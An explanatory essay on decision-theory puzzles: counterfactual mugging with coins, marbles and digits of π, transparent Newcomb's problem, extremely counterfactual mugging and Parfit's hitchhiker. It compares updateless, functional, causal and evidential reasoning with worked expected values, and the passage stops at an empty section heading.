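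Using your real past self doesn't work either. In another case from the thread, Omega tells you that, because of a quirk in your neurology, you would have agreed to stake $100 against $46.32 on a fair coin. It then says you lost and asks whether you will pay. The bet's expected value before the flip was about −$27. One participant answered that he wouldn't pay, because he cares about the right answer and not about whatever his brain would have produced. So the past self whose commitments are supposed to bind you has to reason better than you did, but still not know how the coin landed.

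#### A marble instead of a coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), MBlume replaced the coin with an urn holding either a red or a blue marble. Omega looks at the marble. If it is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units, provided you would have paid had it been blue. You have spent much of your life investigating the marble, and your probability that it is red has gone up and down. Without your knowledge, other people have been running a prediction market on the colour, and Omega now shows you a graph of the prices. MBlume asks which probability you should use.

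Let *r* be the probability of red. The prior value of paying is

1,000 × *r* − 1,000 × (1 − *r*) = 1,000 × (2*r* − 1),

which is 200 if *r* is 0.6 and −200 if *r* is 0.4. A small change in your estimate can therefore reverse the decision. In Nesov's game, the probability of heads has to be only about 1% for paying to be worthwhile, so almost any prior gives the same answer, and readers had no need to ask where the one half came from.

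A commenter suggested doing the best you can with all the information you have. That would include Omega's announcement that the marble is blue, so *r* would be zero and you would always refuse. Another replied that you need a probability that ignores the announcement, and called this an alien question about probability. He compared it to the problem courts face when they must judge what someone could have foreseen while avoiding hindsight bias. He said the tricky part is deciding which partial information counts.

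Part of this question has an answer if Omega's predictions are specific enough. If, on red, Omega predicts what you would have done on blue with the same graph and the same past evidence in front of you, then you can use the graph. For each graph you might see, you work out the probability of red given that graph, and you pay if it is above one half. This maximizes the prior value, because your response to one graph doesn't affect the reward you get after another. You should not use the announcement, because its content differs between the two sides of the bet. So the right estimate is the last one you had before Omega told you the colour, improved by the graph.

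This answer depends on the evidence staying fixed. Omega might instead predict what you would have done in a world where the marble had been blue all along. In that world, your investigations might have gone differently and the market might have settled on another price. Your response to one body of evidence would then affect your reward when you have different evidence, so you would have to compare complete policies using your probabilities from before you began investigating.

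#### How far back to go

An agent could also have a prior that gives heads no weight. Suppose someone builds it after the coin has landed tails, and its probabilities and preferences cover only worlds in which that happened. The prior value of paying is then −$100. This agent can be perfectly updateless and still refuse, because UDT requires an agent to keep using its prior but doesn't specify which prior it should have.

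In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up he published in September 2009, Nesov suggested that the human brain may stop caring about the heads outcome once it learns that the coin landed tails. He had already changed his mind a couple of times about whether a human should pay, but for the time being he trusted the normative theory more than he trusted the brain.

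Your real past isn't a suitable point from which to choose a policy, because you hadn't heard of the game before the toss. If you go back far enough to be sure you know nothing about the result, you also lose much of the knowledge you would want to keep. For example, a doctor would not want to treat patients by the policy she would have chosen before medical school.

The alternative is to judge the policy as an idealized earlier self would, who knows everything you know except the result of the toss. This is easy with one coin, but in general you need a rule for what knowledge to remove. Removing whatever makes paying look pointless would assume the conclusion. The urn suggests a better rule, which is to remove what you would not have known if the bet had gone the other way. But this rule applies only when you can say what that outcome would have been like, which is sometimes hard.

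### When the coin is a digit of π

Nesov's follow-up replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega tells you that it has just found out the 10,000th decimal digit of π. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on an even digit. You didn't know the digit beforehand, so you regarded odd and even as equally likely. Writers on the subject call such a fact a *logical coin* and your ignorance of it *logical uncertainty*.

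If you consider only your probabilities, paying still has a prior value of $4,950. But the 10,000th digit of π could not have been odd, so it is no longer clear what it means to say that Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit.

A reader objected that Omega could have known the digit beforehand, so it has a reliable way of extracting money from you. Nesov replied that, as in the original problem, Omega decides whether to run the game independently of the game's parameters and isn't trying to win. For a coin, this means that Omega would have run the game on heads too, but we need another interpretation for a digit.

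Nesov's post suggests treating the *position* of the digit as the random quantity. Omega picks a position by a method that doesn't depend on whether the digit there is odd or even. The number 10,000 then serves as the coin toss, and "had the digit been odd" means "had Omega picked a position with an odd digit".

The first ten decimals of π, which are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5, illustrate the difference. Suppose someone who has never learned them always pays when asked. A predictor that plays at all ten positions asks him for money at the second, sixth and seventh, where the digits are even. He loses $300 there and receives $70,000 at the other seven. An opportunistic predictor plays only at the three even positions and collects $300. Both predictors tell him the same story each time they ask. The digits are equally fixed in both cases, so the fairness of the bet depends on how the predictor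 picks the positions.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), a later forum post, drew a comment with much the same conclusion. You can ignore how Omega works if the coin is quantum, because the toss separates the result from whatever Omega was thinking, but not if the coin is logical, because the result was already knowable when Omega designed the game. The commenter thought that everything depends on Omega's original motivation, and so on whether the choice was fair, which would amount to a quantum coin toss somewhere in the causal chain.

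#### What would you have done if the digit had been even?

The reward rule has a difficulty of its own. Take the 10,001st digit, which is 5 and therefore odd. Omega now has to decide whether to give you $10,000, and for this it must know what you would have done if the digit had been even. Suppose that you are a program containing this line:

```
if Is_Even(Pi(10001)): give $100
```

Omega can't find out by running the program as it stands, because the condition is false and the program gives nothing. Nesov's Omega therefore replaces the condition with "true" and runs the rest. The altered program gives $100, so you get your prize.

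Critics doubted that such surgery always has a correct result. One asked whether Nesov would still pay if the bet were about whether 0 is even, and how Omega would then work out what would happen if 0 were odd. The same commenter argued that there is no objective answer to what you would do if the 10,001st digit were even, because the answer depends on the details of Omega's code. If you knew those details, you would rewrite your own code in whatever way made Omega's surgery favour you. No decision algorithm could be reflectively consistent across all such problems, because each Omega might reward a different rewriting.

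Nesov replied that the cases differ in degree. All your knowledge about the 10,001st digit may come from a single procedure, which Omega can find and replace. Your knowledge that 1 is odd is involved in almost all your thinking, so replacing it would be much harder and the result much less intuitive. The reply is plausible for a well-organized program but gives no general method for finding which part to replace, and Nesov acknowledged that the relevant procedure might not be a separate piece of the code.

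The critic also described a simpler way out. Omega could predict what you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was even. That question has an objective answer, because Omega can run your code on that input. But this works only if you take Omega's word for the digit. Under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a commenter imagined an agent that checks the digit before paying. If the digit is odd, the agent would find that out, so there is no fact about what it would do after verifying that the digit is even. You could ask what it would do if its checking procedure malfunctioned, but then the agent would have to doubt its own faculties.

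Dai suggested that an agent that finds an even digit should still pay, because it might be an altered copy in which Omega has replaced the answer. It can't tell whether it is that copy or the original, so its calculation doesn't settle whether the digit is even. It should therefore act as if it didn't know, and pay. Like the argument that you might be Omega's simulation, this works only if Omega really runs such a copy.

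Another proposal under the same post is to compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, then "the digit is even" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies everything. So "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" can both be proved, and Omega can't choose between them by logic alone. Under the proposal, Omega uses the one with the shorter proof. You can prove that the agent pays by reading one line of its code, but to prove that it refuses, you would first have to show that the digit is odd, which might take a million steps.

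A reader objected that someone might discover a very short proof that the digit is odd, and the agent could then lose its prize through no fault of its own. The reply was that a logical coin is supposed to be harder to work out than simple facts about the agent. If Omega had bet on whether 1 equals 1, even a CDT agent would have known the result in advance and would never have committed itself to paying.

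None of these methods is as well justified as causal reasoning is for ordinary coins. *counterfactuals thick and thin*, a post on the different kinds of "what if" question, points out that in everyday cases we can use a causal model of the world to determine which answer is correct, but we have nothing like it for logical uncertainty.

### Paying after you have calculated the digit

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument that an updateless agent should pay even when the digit has become obvious to it. The argument builds on a problem of Dai's, in which an AI has to write a program that will replace it. The new program will face Omega's game with the millionth digit of π, which it will be able to calculate although the AI can't.

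The only feature of the successor that matters is whether it pays when asked. By building one that pays, the AI in effect accepts a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. It accepts because it thinks the two are equally likely. The successor then calculates with certainty that the digit is even, and has to pay the $100 anyway.

If the AI would want its successor to behave like this, reflective consistency seems to require the same of the AI itself. It would need a fixed *logical prior*, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using even after proving or refuting them. This is startling, according to the post, because an agent with such a prior would keep making sacrifices for the sake of worlds it knows to be impossible.

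Like the argument from precommitment, this one gives a reason to build an agent that pays, but not yet a reason to pay. A commenter added an objection specific to logical coins. Seeing an ordinary coin land tells you which of a fixed set of possible worlds you are in, and UDT can still consider the whole set. But when you calculate a digit, you learn that some worlds in the set aren't possible after all. The commenter thought that this broke UDT's assumptions, and leaned towards not paying.

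Others saw no difference in principle between ignorance of mathematics and ignorance of the world. One imagined a safe that contains an ordinary fact about the world and whose combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. Your ignorance of the contents is then also ignorance of the mathematics, and it feels like any other kind. The example shows that the two kinds of ignorance can coincide. But we can't use it to decide how to value the impossible side of the bet, because the safe's owner could have put something else inside, while no one could have changed a digit of π.

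Whether an agent should pay depends partly on how much it can calculate. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a report on ideas developed largely with the researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the claim that a "stupid" agent, one that can't compute the logical coin, should agree to pay. If the result was always obvious to an agent, the bet never looked good to it. Most agents are between the two, because they are uncertain at first and work out the result later.

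One proposal for such agents uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and improves these probabilities as it computes. The agent could choose its policy using the probabilities from an early stage and follow it regardless of what it calculates later. Suppose its probability that the digit is odd is 50% early on and 0.1% after a long calculation. Paying is worthwhile if the probability is above about 1%, so the agent will pay if it fixes its policy early and refuse if it waits. Thinking longer before choosing a policy can therefore lower the agent's expected payoff, as judged by its early probabilities.

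But the agent also has good reason to wait, because its early probabilities are crude and a little more calculation might show that a policy based on them is bad. If it fixes its policy very late, the policy will take account of nearly everything, including the digit. At some point in between, the agent knows enough to understand the game but not enough to know the result, and there is no general rule for finding that point.

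Choosing early also exposes the agent to opportunists. With a coin, an opportunist has to wait for tails. With digits of π, a predictor that can compute faster than the agent can go looking for an even digit and will always find one. If *c* is again the probability that the predictor is committed, which here means that it picks positions without regard to the digits, paying is worth

*c* × $4,950 − (1 − *c*) × $100,

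so *c* has to be above about 2% instead of 1%.

An agent that ignores its own calculation of the digit can still use other evidence. Suppose the two kinds of predictor are equally likely, the offers keep coming, and each reward depends only on what the agent would have done in that round after the same history. A committed predictor has a 1 in 64 chance of asking for money six times in a row, while an opportunist always asks. After six requests and no prizes, the probability that the predictor is committed falls to 1/65, or about 1.5%. The best policy, even as judged before the first offer, is to pay the first six times and refuse the seventh.

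## Offers made only to those predicted to refuse, and boxes whose contents can be seen

An opportunist waits for tails, or looks for an even digit, before it asks for money. Omega could also choose whom to ask by predicting their answers. A case from the LessWrong forum, called "extremely counterfactual mugging", works this way and needs no coin. Omega predicts whether you would hand over $100 if it asked. If it predicts that you would, it gives you $1,000 and asks for nothing. If it predicts that you would refuse, it asks you for the $100. The problem is whether to pay when Omega asks, given that you know these rules.

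With a perfect predictor, people disposed to pay receive $1,000 without being asked for anything, while people disposed to refuse are asked, refuse, and receive nothing. The policy of paying is therefore worth $1,000 more than the policy of refusing. But if Omega is asking you, you can no longer receive the $1,000 and paying only costs you $100, so you will refuse if you consider only the consequences of the act itself.

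The same gap appears in counterfactual mugging, but there a payer loses $100 half the time, however accurate Omega is. In this version, everyone gets either the reward or the request for money, depending only on Omega's prediction, so a payer loses money only when Omega makes a mistake.

### How accurate Omega must be

Let *p* be Omega's accuracy, the same for payers and refusers. If your policy is to pay, you receive $1,000 when the forecast is right. When it is wrong, Omega asks you for $100 and you pay:

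*p* × $1,000 − (1 − *p*) × $100 = $1,100 × *p* − $100.

If your policy is to refuse, you receive nothing when the forecast is right and $1,000 when Omega wrongly takes you for a payer:

(1 − *p*) × $1,000 = $1,000 − $1,000 × *p*.

Paying is the better policy when $2,100 × *p* exceeds $1,100, which means *p* must be greater than 11/21, or about 0.524. If the offer also depended on a coin, with the same stakes, the accuracy would have to be above 0.55, because people who pay in that version also lose money when Omega predicts correctly.

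It is easy to forget that refusers win when Omega wrongly predicts they will pay. One forum reader worked out the payer's expected payoff correctly but wrote that refusers "trivially get 0". If that were true, paying would be the better policy at any accuracy above 1/11. Payers would then seem to do better even if Omega guessed at random, since they would average $450, but refusers would actually average $500.

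At 99% accuracy, the policy of paying is worth $989 and the policy of refusing is worth $10. Out of 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, Omega would ask about 10 payers and 990 refusers for money, so almost everyone it asks will refuse.

### The absent-minded driver

A commenter compared this game to the absent-minded driver, a standard puzzle in game theory. A man is driving home past two exits that look alike, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Taking the first exit is worth 0 to him, taking the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. If he drives past each exit with probability *y*, his expected payoff is 4*y*(1 − *y*) + *y*². This is highest at *y* = 2/3, so he does best by choosing at random with that probability of driving on.

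In extremely counterfactual mugging, you also make one decision in two places: inside Omega's forecast, and again if Omega asks. Suppose you pay with probability *x*, and Omega's forecast is a fresh random draw with the same odds. With probability *x* the draw comes out "pay" and you receive $1,000. Otherwise Omega asks, and you lose $100 with probability *x*. The prior value is

1,000*x* − 100*x*(1 − *x*) = 900*x* + 100*x*².

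This rises all the way from $0 at *x* = 0 to $1,000 at *x* = 1. Paying half the time is worth $475. So the best policy is to always pay, although the game has the same layout as the driver's game.

The two cases differ in their payoffs. The driver's best result requires him to act differently at two exits he can't tell apart, which he can do only by randomizing. Your best result requires you to answer "pay" at the first point, and if you always do, you never reach the second.

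Another reader suggested paying with probability 51%. If Omega learns that probability and predicts the more likely choice, it will predict that you pay, and you will get the $1,000 every time. This works against this kind of predictor, but it earns no more than paying with certainty.

The comparison also fits the story only in part, because the driver doesn't know which exit he has reached, whereas you know that Omega has asked you, unless you think you might be its simulation. If a simulation heard the request and agreed to pay, Omega's announcement would be false, since Omega claims to ask only those it predicts will refuse.

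### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, you can see before choosing whether the large one holds $1,000,000 or nothing. A policy then consists of a choice for each case, so there are four possible policies instead of two.

Visible contents also make it necessary to specify exactly what Omega predicts. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that Omega can't, for every possible agent, fill the large box exactly when the agent will *in fact* take one box. Some agents would take both boxes if they saw the large one full and only the large one if they saw it empty, so Omega would be wrong whether or not it filled the box. With an agent that did the opposite, Omega would be right either way, so the rule wouldn't determine whether to fill the box.

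Omega can avoid both difficulties by predicting how you would respond to a specified sight. Three rules of this kind are possible:

- **Full-box rule:** the large box is full only if you would take one box on seeing it full.
- **Empty-box rule:** it is full only if you would take one box on seeing it empty.
- **Both-cases rule:** it is full only if you would take one box in either case.

With a perfect predictor, the policies earn:

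| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Both-cases rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box either way | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Both either way | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

No single policy is best under every rule. "Both if full, one if empty" earns the most money in the table under the empty-box rule and the least under the other two. Someone who knows only that Omega predicts their choice and that the boxes are transparent can't tell which policy earns the most, although taking one box whether the box is full or empty earns a million under all three rules.

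Newcomb's original puzzle avoids this ambiguity because the chooser sees the same thing whatever the opaque box holds. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which made transparent boxes familiar to this literature, discusses more than one rule. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) used the full-box rule, under which the predictor runs a simulation on the tentative assumption that you will see the million. Yudkowsky's correction to *Timeless Decision Theory* describes the both-cases rule from *Good and Real*, with an Omega that errs 1% of the time.

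#### The empty-box rule and extremely counterfactual mugging

The empty-box rule turns the problem into extremely counterfactual mugging with larger stakes. Under this rule, what you would do on seeing a full box doesn't affect whether the box is filled, so you may as well plan to take both boxes in that case and decide only what to do if the large box is empty. If you count the $1,000 in the small box as money you already have, you gain $1,000,000 when the large box is full, and when it is empty you can keep your $1,000 or give it up for nothing.

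Giving up the thousand corresponds to paying Omega, and the sight of the empty box corresponds to the request. The accuracy thresholds follow one formula. With a reward *R* and a demand *D*, being willing to give up *D* is the better policy when

*p* > (*R* + *D*) / (2*R* + *D*).

For $1,000 and $100 this is 11/21. For $1,000,000 and $1,000 it is about 0.50025.

### Can Omega ask someone who would pay?

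Several readers of extremely counterfactual mugging thought it involved no decision. They argued that if Omega is always right and has asked you for money, you will refuse, whatever you now think. One of them listed five claims that can't all be true: Omega is trustworthy, it predicts with certainty, it asks only people it predicts will refuse, it has asked this person, and she pays. Another said that even if he decided to pay, he should expect something to stop him, such as a stolen wallet or wind carrying off the money, because either would be less surprising than a mistake by Omega.

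These readers are right that the story as told can't include both a payer and a perfect Omega. But someone can have a policy of paying without ever being asked to pay. A payer collects her $1,000 because Omega correctly predicts that she would pay if asked.

#### "If asked, you would pay"

cousin_it found a further difficulty in the wording. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose you have firmly decided to refuse, and Omega, besides following the rules, has resolved to give you $1,000 no matter what. It can then prove that it will never ask you. So "if Omega asks, you pay" is trivially true, and the rules tell Omega to give you the $1,000. It has kept to the letter of the rules and rewarded a refuser.

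Read this way, the rules determine what happens to a payer but not to a refuser. Omega has to reward a payer, because she would pay if asked, and the request would then break the rules. It can ask a refuser and be right about him, or never ask him and be trivially right. A payer still gets the $1,000 for certain, but a refuser may now get it too.

The reply was that this Omega doesn't follow the rules of the intended problem. An agent's policy includes a response to "Omega asks for $100" even if Omega never asks, just as a program has an output for inputs that nobody has typed. Omega is supposed to work out that response and act on it. If it gives the reward regardless, the agent's choice of policy makes no difference, so the case can't test that choice.

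cousin_it thought that this answered a different question from the one in the story. The story says that Omega asks *you*. An agent that knows its own code and Omega's might be able to prove that it will get the reward, and then hear Omega ask for the money. If it believes what it hears, it believes a contradiction. If it treats the request as a mere input, to look up in its policy without believing it, then it has to stop trusting Omega's words halfway through a story that began by telling it to trust them.

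The reply seems right about what Omega should compute, but it doesn't resolve cousin_it's complaint, because it leaves open how an agent should decide which parts of its experience to believe and which to treat only as inputs.

#### Why a small error rate helps

Impossible observations cause a more technical problem for EDT. To evaluate paying, an EDT agent needs its expected payoff given that Omega asks and it pays, which requires dividing by the probability that both happen. With a perfect predictor that probability is zero, so the expected payoff is undefined. Under the full-box rule, the expected payoff of taking both boxes is likewise undefined once the agent sees the million.

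Now let Omega make mistakes with some small probability *e*. The probability that Omega asks and the agent pays is then *e* multiplied by the probability that the agent is a payer. As long as the agent gives itself some chance of being one, the division goes through:

- Pay, given the request: −$100
- Refuse, given the request: $0

EDT now recommends refusing, however small *e* is, because once Omega has asked, the agent knows exactly what each act will bring. A small *e* also hardly changes the prior value of a policy of paying. At an error rate of one in a million, a payer still expects almost exactly $1,000.

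An error rate also greatly weakens cousin_it's objection. If every kind of agent is sometimes asked to pay, "would pay if asked" describes something that actually happens, and an Omega that rewarded every refuser would be wrong too often to be reliable.

With transparent boxes, Drescher's 1% error rate gives these prior values. An error means that Omega fills the large box when its rule requires it to be empty, or leaves it empty when the rule requires it to be full.

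| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Both-cases rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box either way | $990,000 | $990,000 | **$990,000** |
| One if full, both if empty | **$990,010** | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $10,010 | **$990,990** | $10,010 |
| Both either way | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The predictor's errors break the tie under the full-box rule. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which adopts that rule, explains that an agent facing an empty box can freely take the $1,000, since the prediction concerned only what it would do if it saw both boxes full. Here, taking the money adds $10 on average, because there is a 1% chance that the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty.

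#### What a request tells a payer about Omega

If you pay when Omega asks, you have seen it make a mistake, and a reader remarked that this should sharply lower your confidence in it. Suppose that before you meet Omega, you think it is equally likely to be 99% accurate or to guess at random. If you are sure you would pay, a random guesser is fifty times more likely to ask you than a 99% accurate predictor is. Once Omega asks, you should be about 98% confident that it is guessing.

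An updateless agent pays, because it picks the policy that is best before the request is made. At that point Omega's average accuracy is 74.5%, so the policy of paying is worth $719.50 and the policy of refusing is worth $255. Most of the people who end up paying face an Omega that knows nothing about them, and against such a guesser the policy of paying is worth only $450, compared with $500 for refusing. But refusing for that reason would mean updating on the request, which an updateless agent doesn't do.

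### Leaving the thousand when you can see the million

Suppose that, under the full-box rule, you see the million in the large box. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't empty the large one. As Arbital observes, EDT recommends the same. Taking one box gives you no new evidence about contents you can already see, and an EDT agent that imagines taking both concludes that Omega has made its first mistake, not that the box is really empty. Omega foresees this, so EDT agents almost never find the box full.

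With transparent boxes, EDT agents end up poor alongside CDT agents, and have to fall back on the two-boxer's usual explanation that Omega penalizes rational behaviour. For Arbital, this undermines the common assumption that EDT is the theory whose followers get rich on problems of this kind.

Drescher argues for leaving the thousand, starting from a simpler case. In a deterministic universe, the state of the world a billion years ago either did or didn't determine, through the laws of physics, that he would raise his right hand now. If he wants it to have done so, he need only raise his hand. He can act for the sake of what that past state was, though his action doesn't change the past or cause anything in it. In the same way, he says, if you were to take both boxes, the large one would not contain a million, even though it does and that can't change.

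Drescher conceded that his conclusion was "more shockingly counter-intuitive" than a brief talk could decisively support, and that he had no full theory of the "would be if" relation behind it. The two cases also differ in what the chooser knows. When Drescher decides whether to raise his hand, he doesn't yet know what the ancient state was, so raising it settles a question that was still open to him. Someone looking at the million already knows what Omega predicted. If Drescher had first read a reliable report that the ancient state was the one he wanted, he would have had no such reason to raise his hand. His further argument, that people who agree with him do better, is true under the full-box rule, but it concerns the disposition, and the person in front of the boxes has already benefited from that.

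Sources disagree about TDT. According to Arbital, a TDT agent takes one box under the full-box rule even if it updates. It supposes that its algorithm outputs "both boxes", infers that the large box would then have been empty, and prefers the million. It couldn't reason this way in counterfactual mugging, where no output could change how the coin landed. In an example with the same rule, MacDermott and colleagues have an updating functional agent take both boxes, because conditioning on the full box fixes its contents in every comparison the agent makes. The two accounts differ on whether the agent keeps what it sees fixed when a supposed choice conflicts with it, and the phrase "choose as if fixing the output of your procedure" doesn't settle this.

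An agent can avoid the dispute by binding itself before it looks, much as Nesov's contract would bind someone with advance notice. It could deposit $1,001 that it gets back only if it takes one box. Even a CDT agent that sees the million would then take one box, because taking both would leave it a dollar worse off. If Omega takes the deposit into account, the agent will very probably find the box full.

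The contents of the box also carry information about anything your choice depends on. Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota with a scheme for exploiting this. You resolve to take one box only if the stock market rises that day, and you don't choose until it closes. If you find the large box full, Omega has predicted that the market will rise, so you buy shares immediately. Such a forecast could be worth more than the million.

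### Taking only an empty box

Under the both-cases rule, you can be sure of qualifying for the million only if you would take just the one box even when you saw it was empty, and leave with nothing. This is stranger than giving up a thousand dollars when you can see the million. Drescher thinks you should take just the empty box if you ever see one.

Readers debated the version with visible contents at length under *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem*, a forum post about which outcomes of the original problem are possible. A defender argued that you should take just the large box whether or not it is full, "and this means it will not be empty". An objector replied that if you are looking at an empty box, the supposedly impossible outcome has already happened. The objector concluded that you will end up taking both boxes if Omega is infallible, and that otherwise you have learned something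 about Omega and should take the thousand.

The defender answered that you haven't seen Omega fail until you have taken the empty box, and by then it is too late to reconsider. He added that you can't be someone who *would* leave the thousand and then take it, because the situation in which you would leave it is exactly the one you are in. He didn't mind how you explained the empty box, as long as the explanation didn't change what you did. His own preferred explanation was that he didn't exist and was only part of a hypothetical, and the objector replied by asking what carrots would taste like if there were no carrots.

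Part of their disagreement depends on the rule Omega uses to fill the box. The defender assumed that Omega leaves the box empty whenever its prediction would be correct either way. An agent that takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty then gets only $1,000, as under the both-cases rule. Under the full-box rule, the same agent gets the million, and leaving the thousand behind when the box is empty gains nothing. The objector's advice to take the thousand would then be right as a policy as well as an act.

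Under the both-cases rule, the defender is right about the policy, which is worth $990,000 at a 1% error rate, while the next best is worth $11,000. But because the predictor makes errors, one one-boxer in a hundred actually sees an empty box, and everyone who does leaves $1,000 behind and gets nothing in return.

The cost of such an act can far exceed the reward that justifies the policy. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, you should never adopt a policy of paying more than the prize, even with a perfect predictor. In extremely counterfactual mugging, the most a payer should be willing to pay rises without bound as the predictor improves, because payers are asked less often. With a reward of $1,000 and 99% accuracy, being a payer is the better policy for any demand below $98,000. At 99.9% accuracy, the limit is $998,000. At 99% accuracy, a payer who expected to gain about $90 from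 her policy could end up handing Omega $90,000. Her willingness to pay makes the request rare, but it doesn't benefit her once Omega has asked.

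## Demands made only to those predicted to pay

Someone who wants to collect money would ask only the people who will pay, which is the reverse of what Omega does in extremely counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega forecasts your answer with accuracy *p* and asks you for $100 only if it predicts that you will pay. If nothing else happens, a payer loses $100 × *p* on average and a refuser loses nothing, so refusing is better. Any reason to pay has to come from what accompanies the demand. A prize or a rescue can make paying the better policy. When the demand comes with a threat, refusing is better, but only if the predictor is accurate enough.

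### Mugging only predicted payers

This variant keeps the coin and the $10,000 prize from Nesov's problem, but Omega asks for money on tails only if it predicts that you will pay. On heads it still rewards only predicted payers. With a perfect predictor, the expected values before the coin toss are still $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, because refusers, whom Omega no longer asks, would have kept their money anyway.

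With an imperfect predictor, the prior values are:

- Pay: 0.5 × *p* × $10,000 − 0.5 × *p* × $100 = $4,950 × *p*
- Refuse: 0.5 × (1 − *p*) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000 × *p*

Paying is better when *p* exceeds 5,000/9,950, or about 0.5025. This threshold is lower than the 0.505 in Nesov's version because a payer whom Omega wrongly expects to refuse no longer loses $100 on tails.

In the original problem, Omega asks everyone whose coin lands tails to pay. Here, it asks only if it also predicted that you would pay, so you can infer that prediction from being asked. If 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers face an Omega that is 99% accurate, it will ask about 495 of the payers and 5 of the refusers.

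This information doesn't give you a reason to pay. Once the coin has landed tails, no forecast can bring you the prize, so paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. CDT and EDT therefore refuse, while an updateless agent pays. If you refuse, you are one of Omega's rare mistakes, and you keep your $100. A perfect Omega makes no such mistakes, so everyone who hears its request pays, even though each of them would do better by refusing. (As with offers made only to refusers, EDT can evaluate the impossible act only if Omega has some small error rate.)

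### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying in the desert when a driver offers to take you to the city. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she will take you only if you agree to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine when you arrive and give it to her. She cannot enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Once you reach the city, you must decide whether to pay.

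Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory* has a similar story with a fare of $100. The driver is Paul Ekman, who is very good at reading fleeting facial expressions. Both of you are perfectly selfish, so he won't rescue you out of kindness and you won't pay out of gratitude.

Count being left in the desert as $0 and survival as $1,000,000. With the $1,000 fare, the prior values are:

- Pay: *p* × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $999,000 × *p*
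- Refuse: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

At 99% accuracy, paying is worth $989,010 and refusing is worth $10,000. Paying is the better policy whenever *p* is above about 0.50025.

Once you are in the city, though, you gain nothing by paying. A CDT agent refuses because paying would only make it $1,000 poorer. An EDT agent refuses because, given that it has already arrived, learning that it had paid would be bad news. An agent of either kind that understands itself can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave it behind. An FDT agent pays because it reasons that if its procedure output "refuse" on arrival, the driver would very probably have left it in the desert.

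Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker's problem is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes under the full-box rule. The ride corresponds to the million and the fare to the thousand. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that framing may explain the difference. Descriptions of Newcomb's problem make the money vivid, while the hitchhiker's story makes dying in the desert vivid. Refusing to pay the driver may also feel like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

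But gratitude and honesty can be good reasons to pay. If breaking your promise would bother you more than losing $1,000, you should pay under CDT too. The problem is whether to pay if breaking it wouldn't bother you.

A version without danger or a promise comes from the comments under Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*. On Monday, Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday, she asks him to return $9, but she can't make him. She convinces him that on Monday she had worked out that FDT would tell him to return the money, and that this amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. An FDT agent in Fred's position compares keeping $11 with receiving only $10, and returns the $9. The commenter meant the case as an objection to FDT, since Fred has $20 and it seems odd for him to decide as though he might have received $10.

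The stakes make a difference here too. If the benefit is *R* and the demand is *D*, paying is the better policy when

*p* > *R* / (2*R* − *D*).

The benefit is Alice's extra $10 and the demand is the $9, so a policy of returning the money leaves Fred better off only if Alice forecasts correctly more than 10 times out of 11. Even if she is never wrong, the policy gains him only $1.

The same formula gives the threshold for payer-only mugging. If the ride were worth $10,000 and the fare were $100, the hitchhiker's prior values would be twice those in payer-only mugging at every level of accuracy. The coin halves both values, so it can't affect which policy is better, but it does affect whether the person who pays is the one who benefits.

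### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

A hitchhiker has already had his ride when he pays. In the terms of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, his case is all-upside, at least if the driver predicts perfectly. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, because only the possible self whose coin landed heads could have received the prize.

The post's example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's forecast. If the agent works out the forecast first and treats it as settled, it takes both boxes. A predictor that expects this leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that decides as though it hadn't worked out the forecast can take one box and get the million.

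One commenter thought that the gain goes to a different possible self in both kinds of case, and that the cases differ in whether your present self would still exist if you chose otherwise. In Nesov's problem, Omega asks you to pay on tails, whatever you are disposed to do, but in Agent Simulates Predictor a different choice would rule out the situation you are in. Someone suggested in reply that what matters is whether the policy is a definite improvement or a gamble, and that this might not always match the commenter's distinction.

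The commenter's test and the suggestion in the reply differ on payer-only mugging. With a perfect Omega, only payers hear the request, just as only payers reach the city with a perfect driver, so the commenter's test groups the two cases together. But a refuser whose coin lands tails keeps $100 that a payer loses, so paying Omega is still a gamble on the coin. The suggestion in the reply is therefore the better guide to who gains and who loses.

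#### Accepting only the all-upside cases

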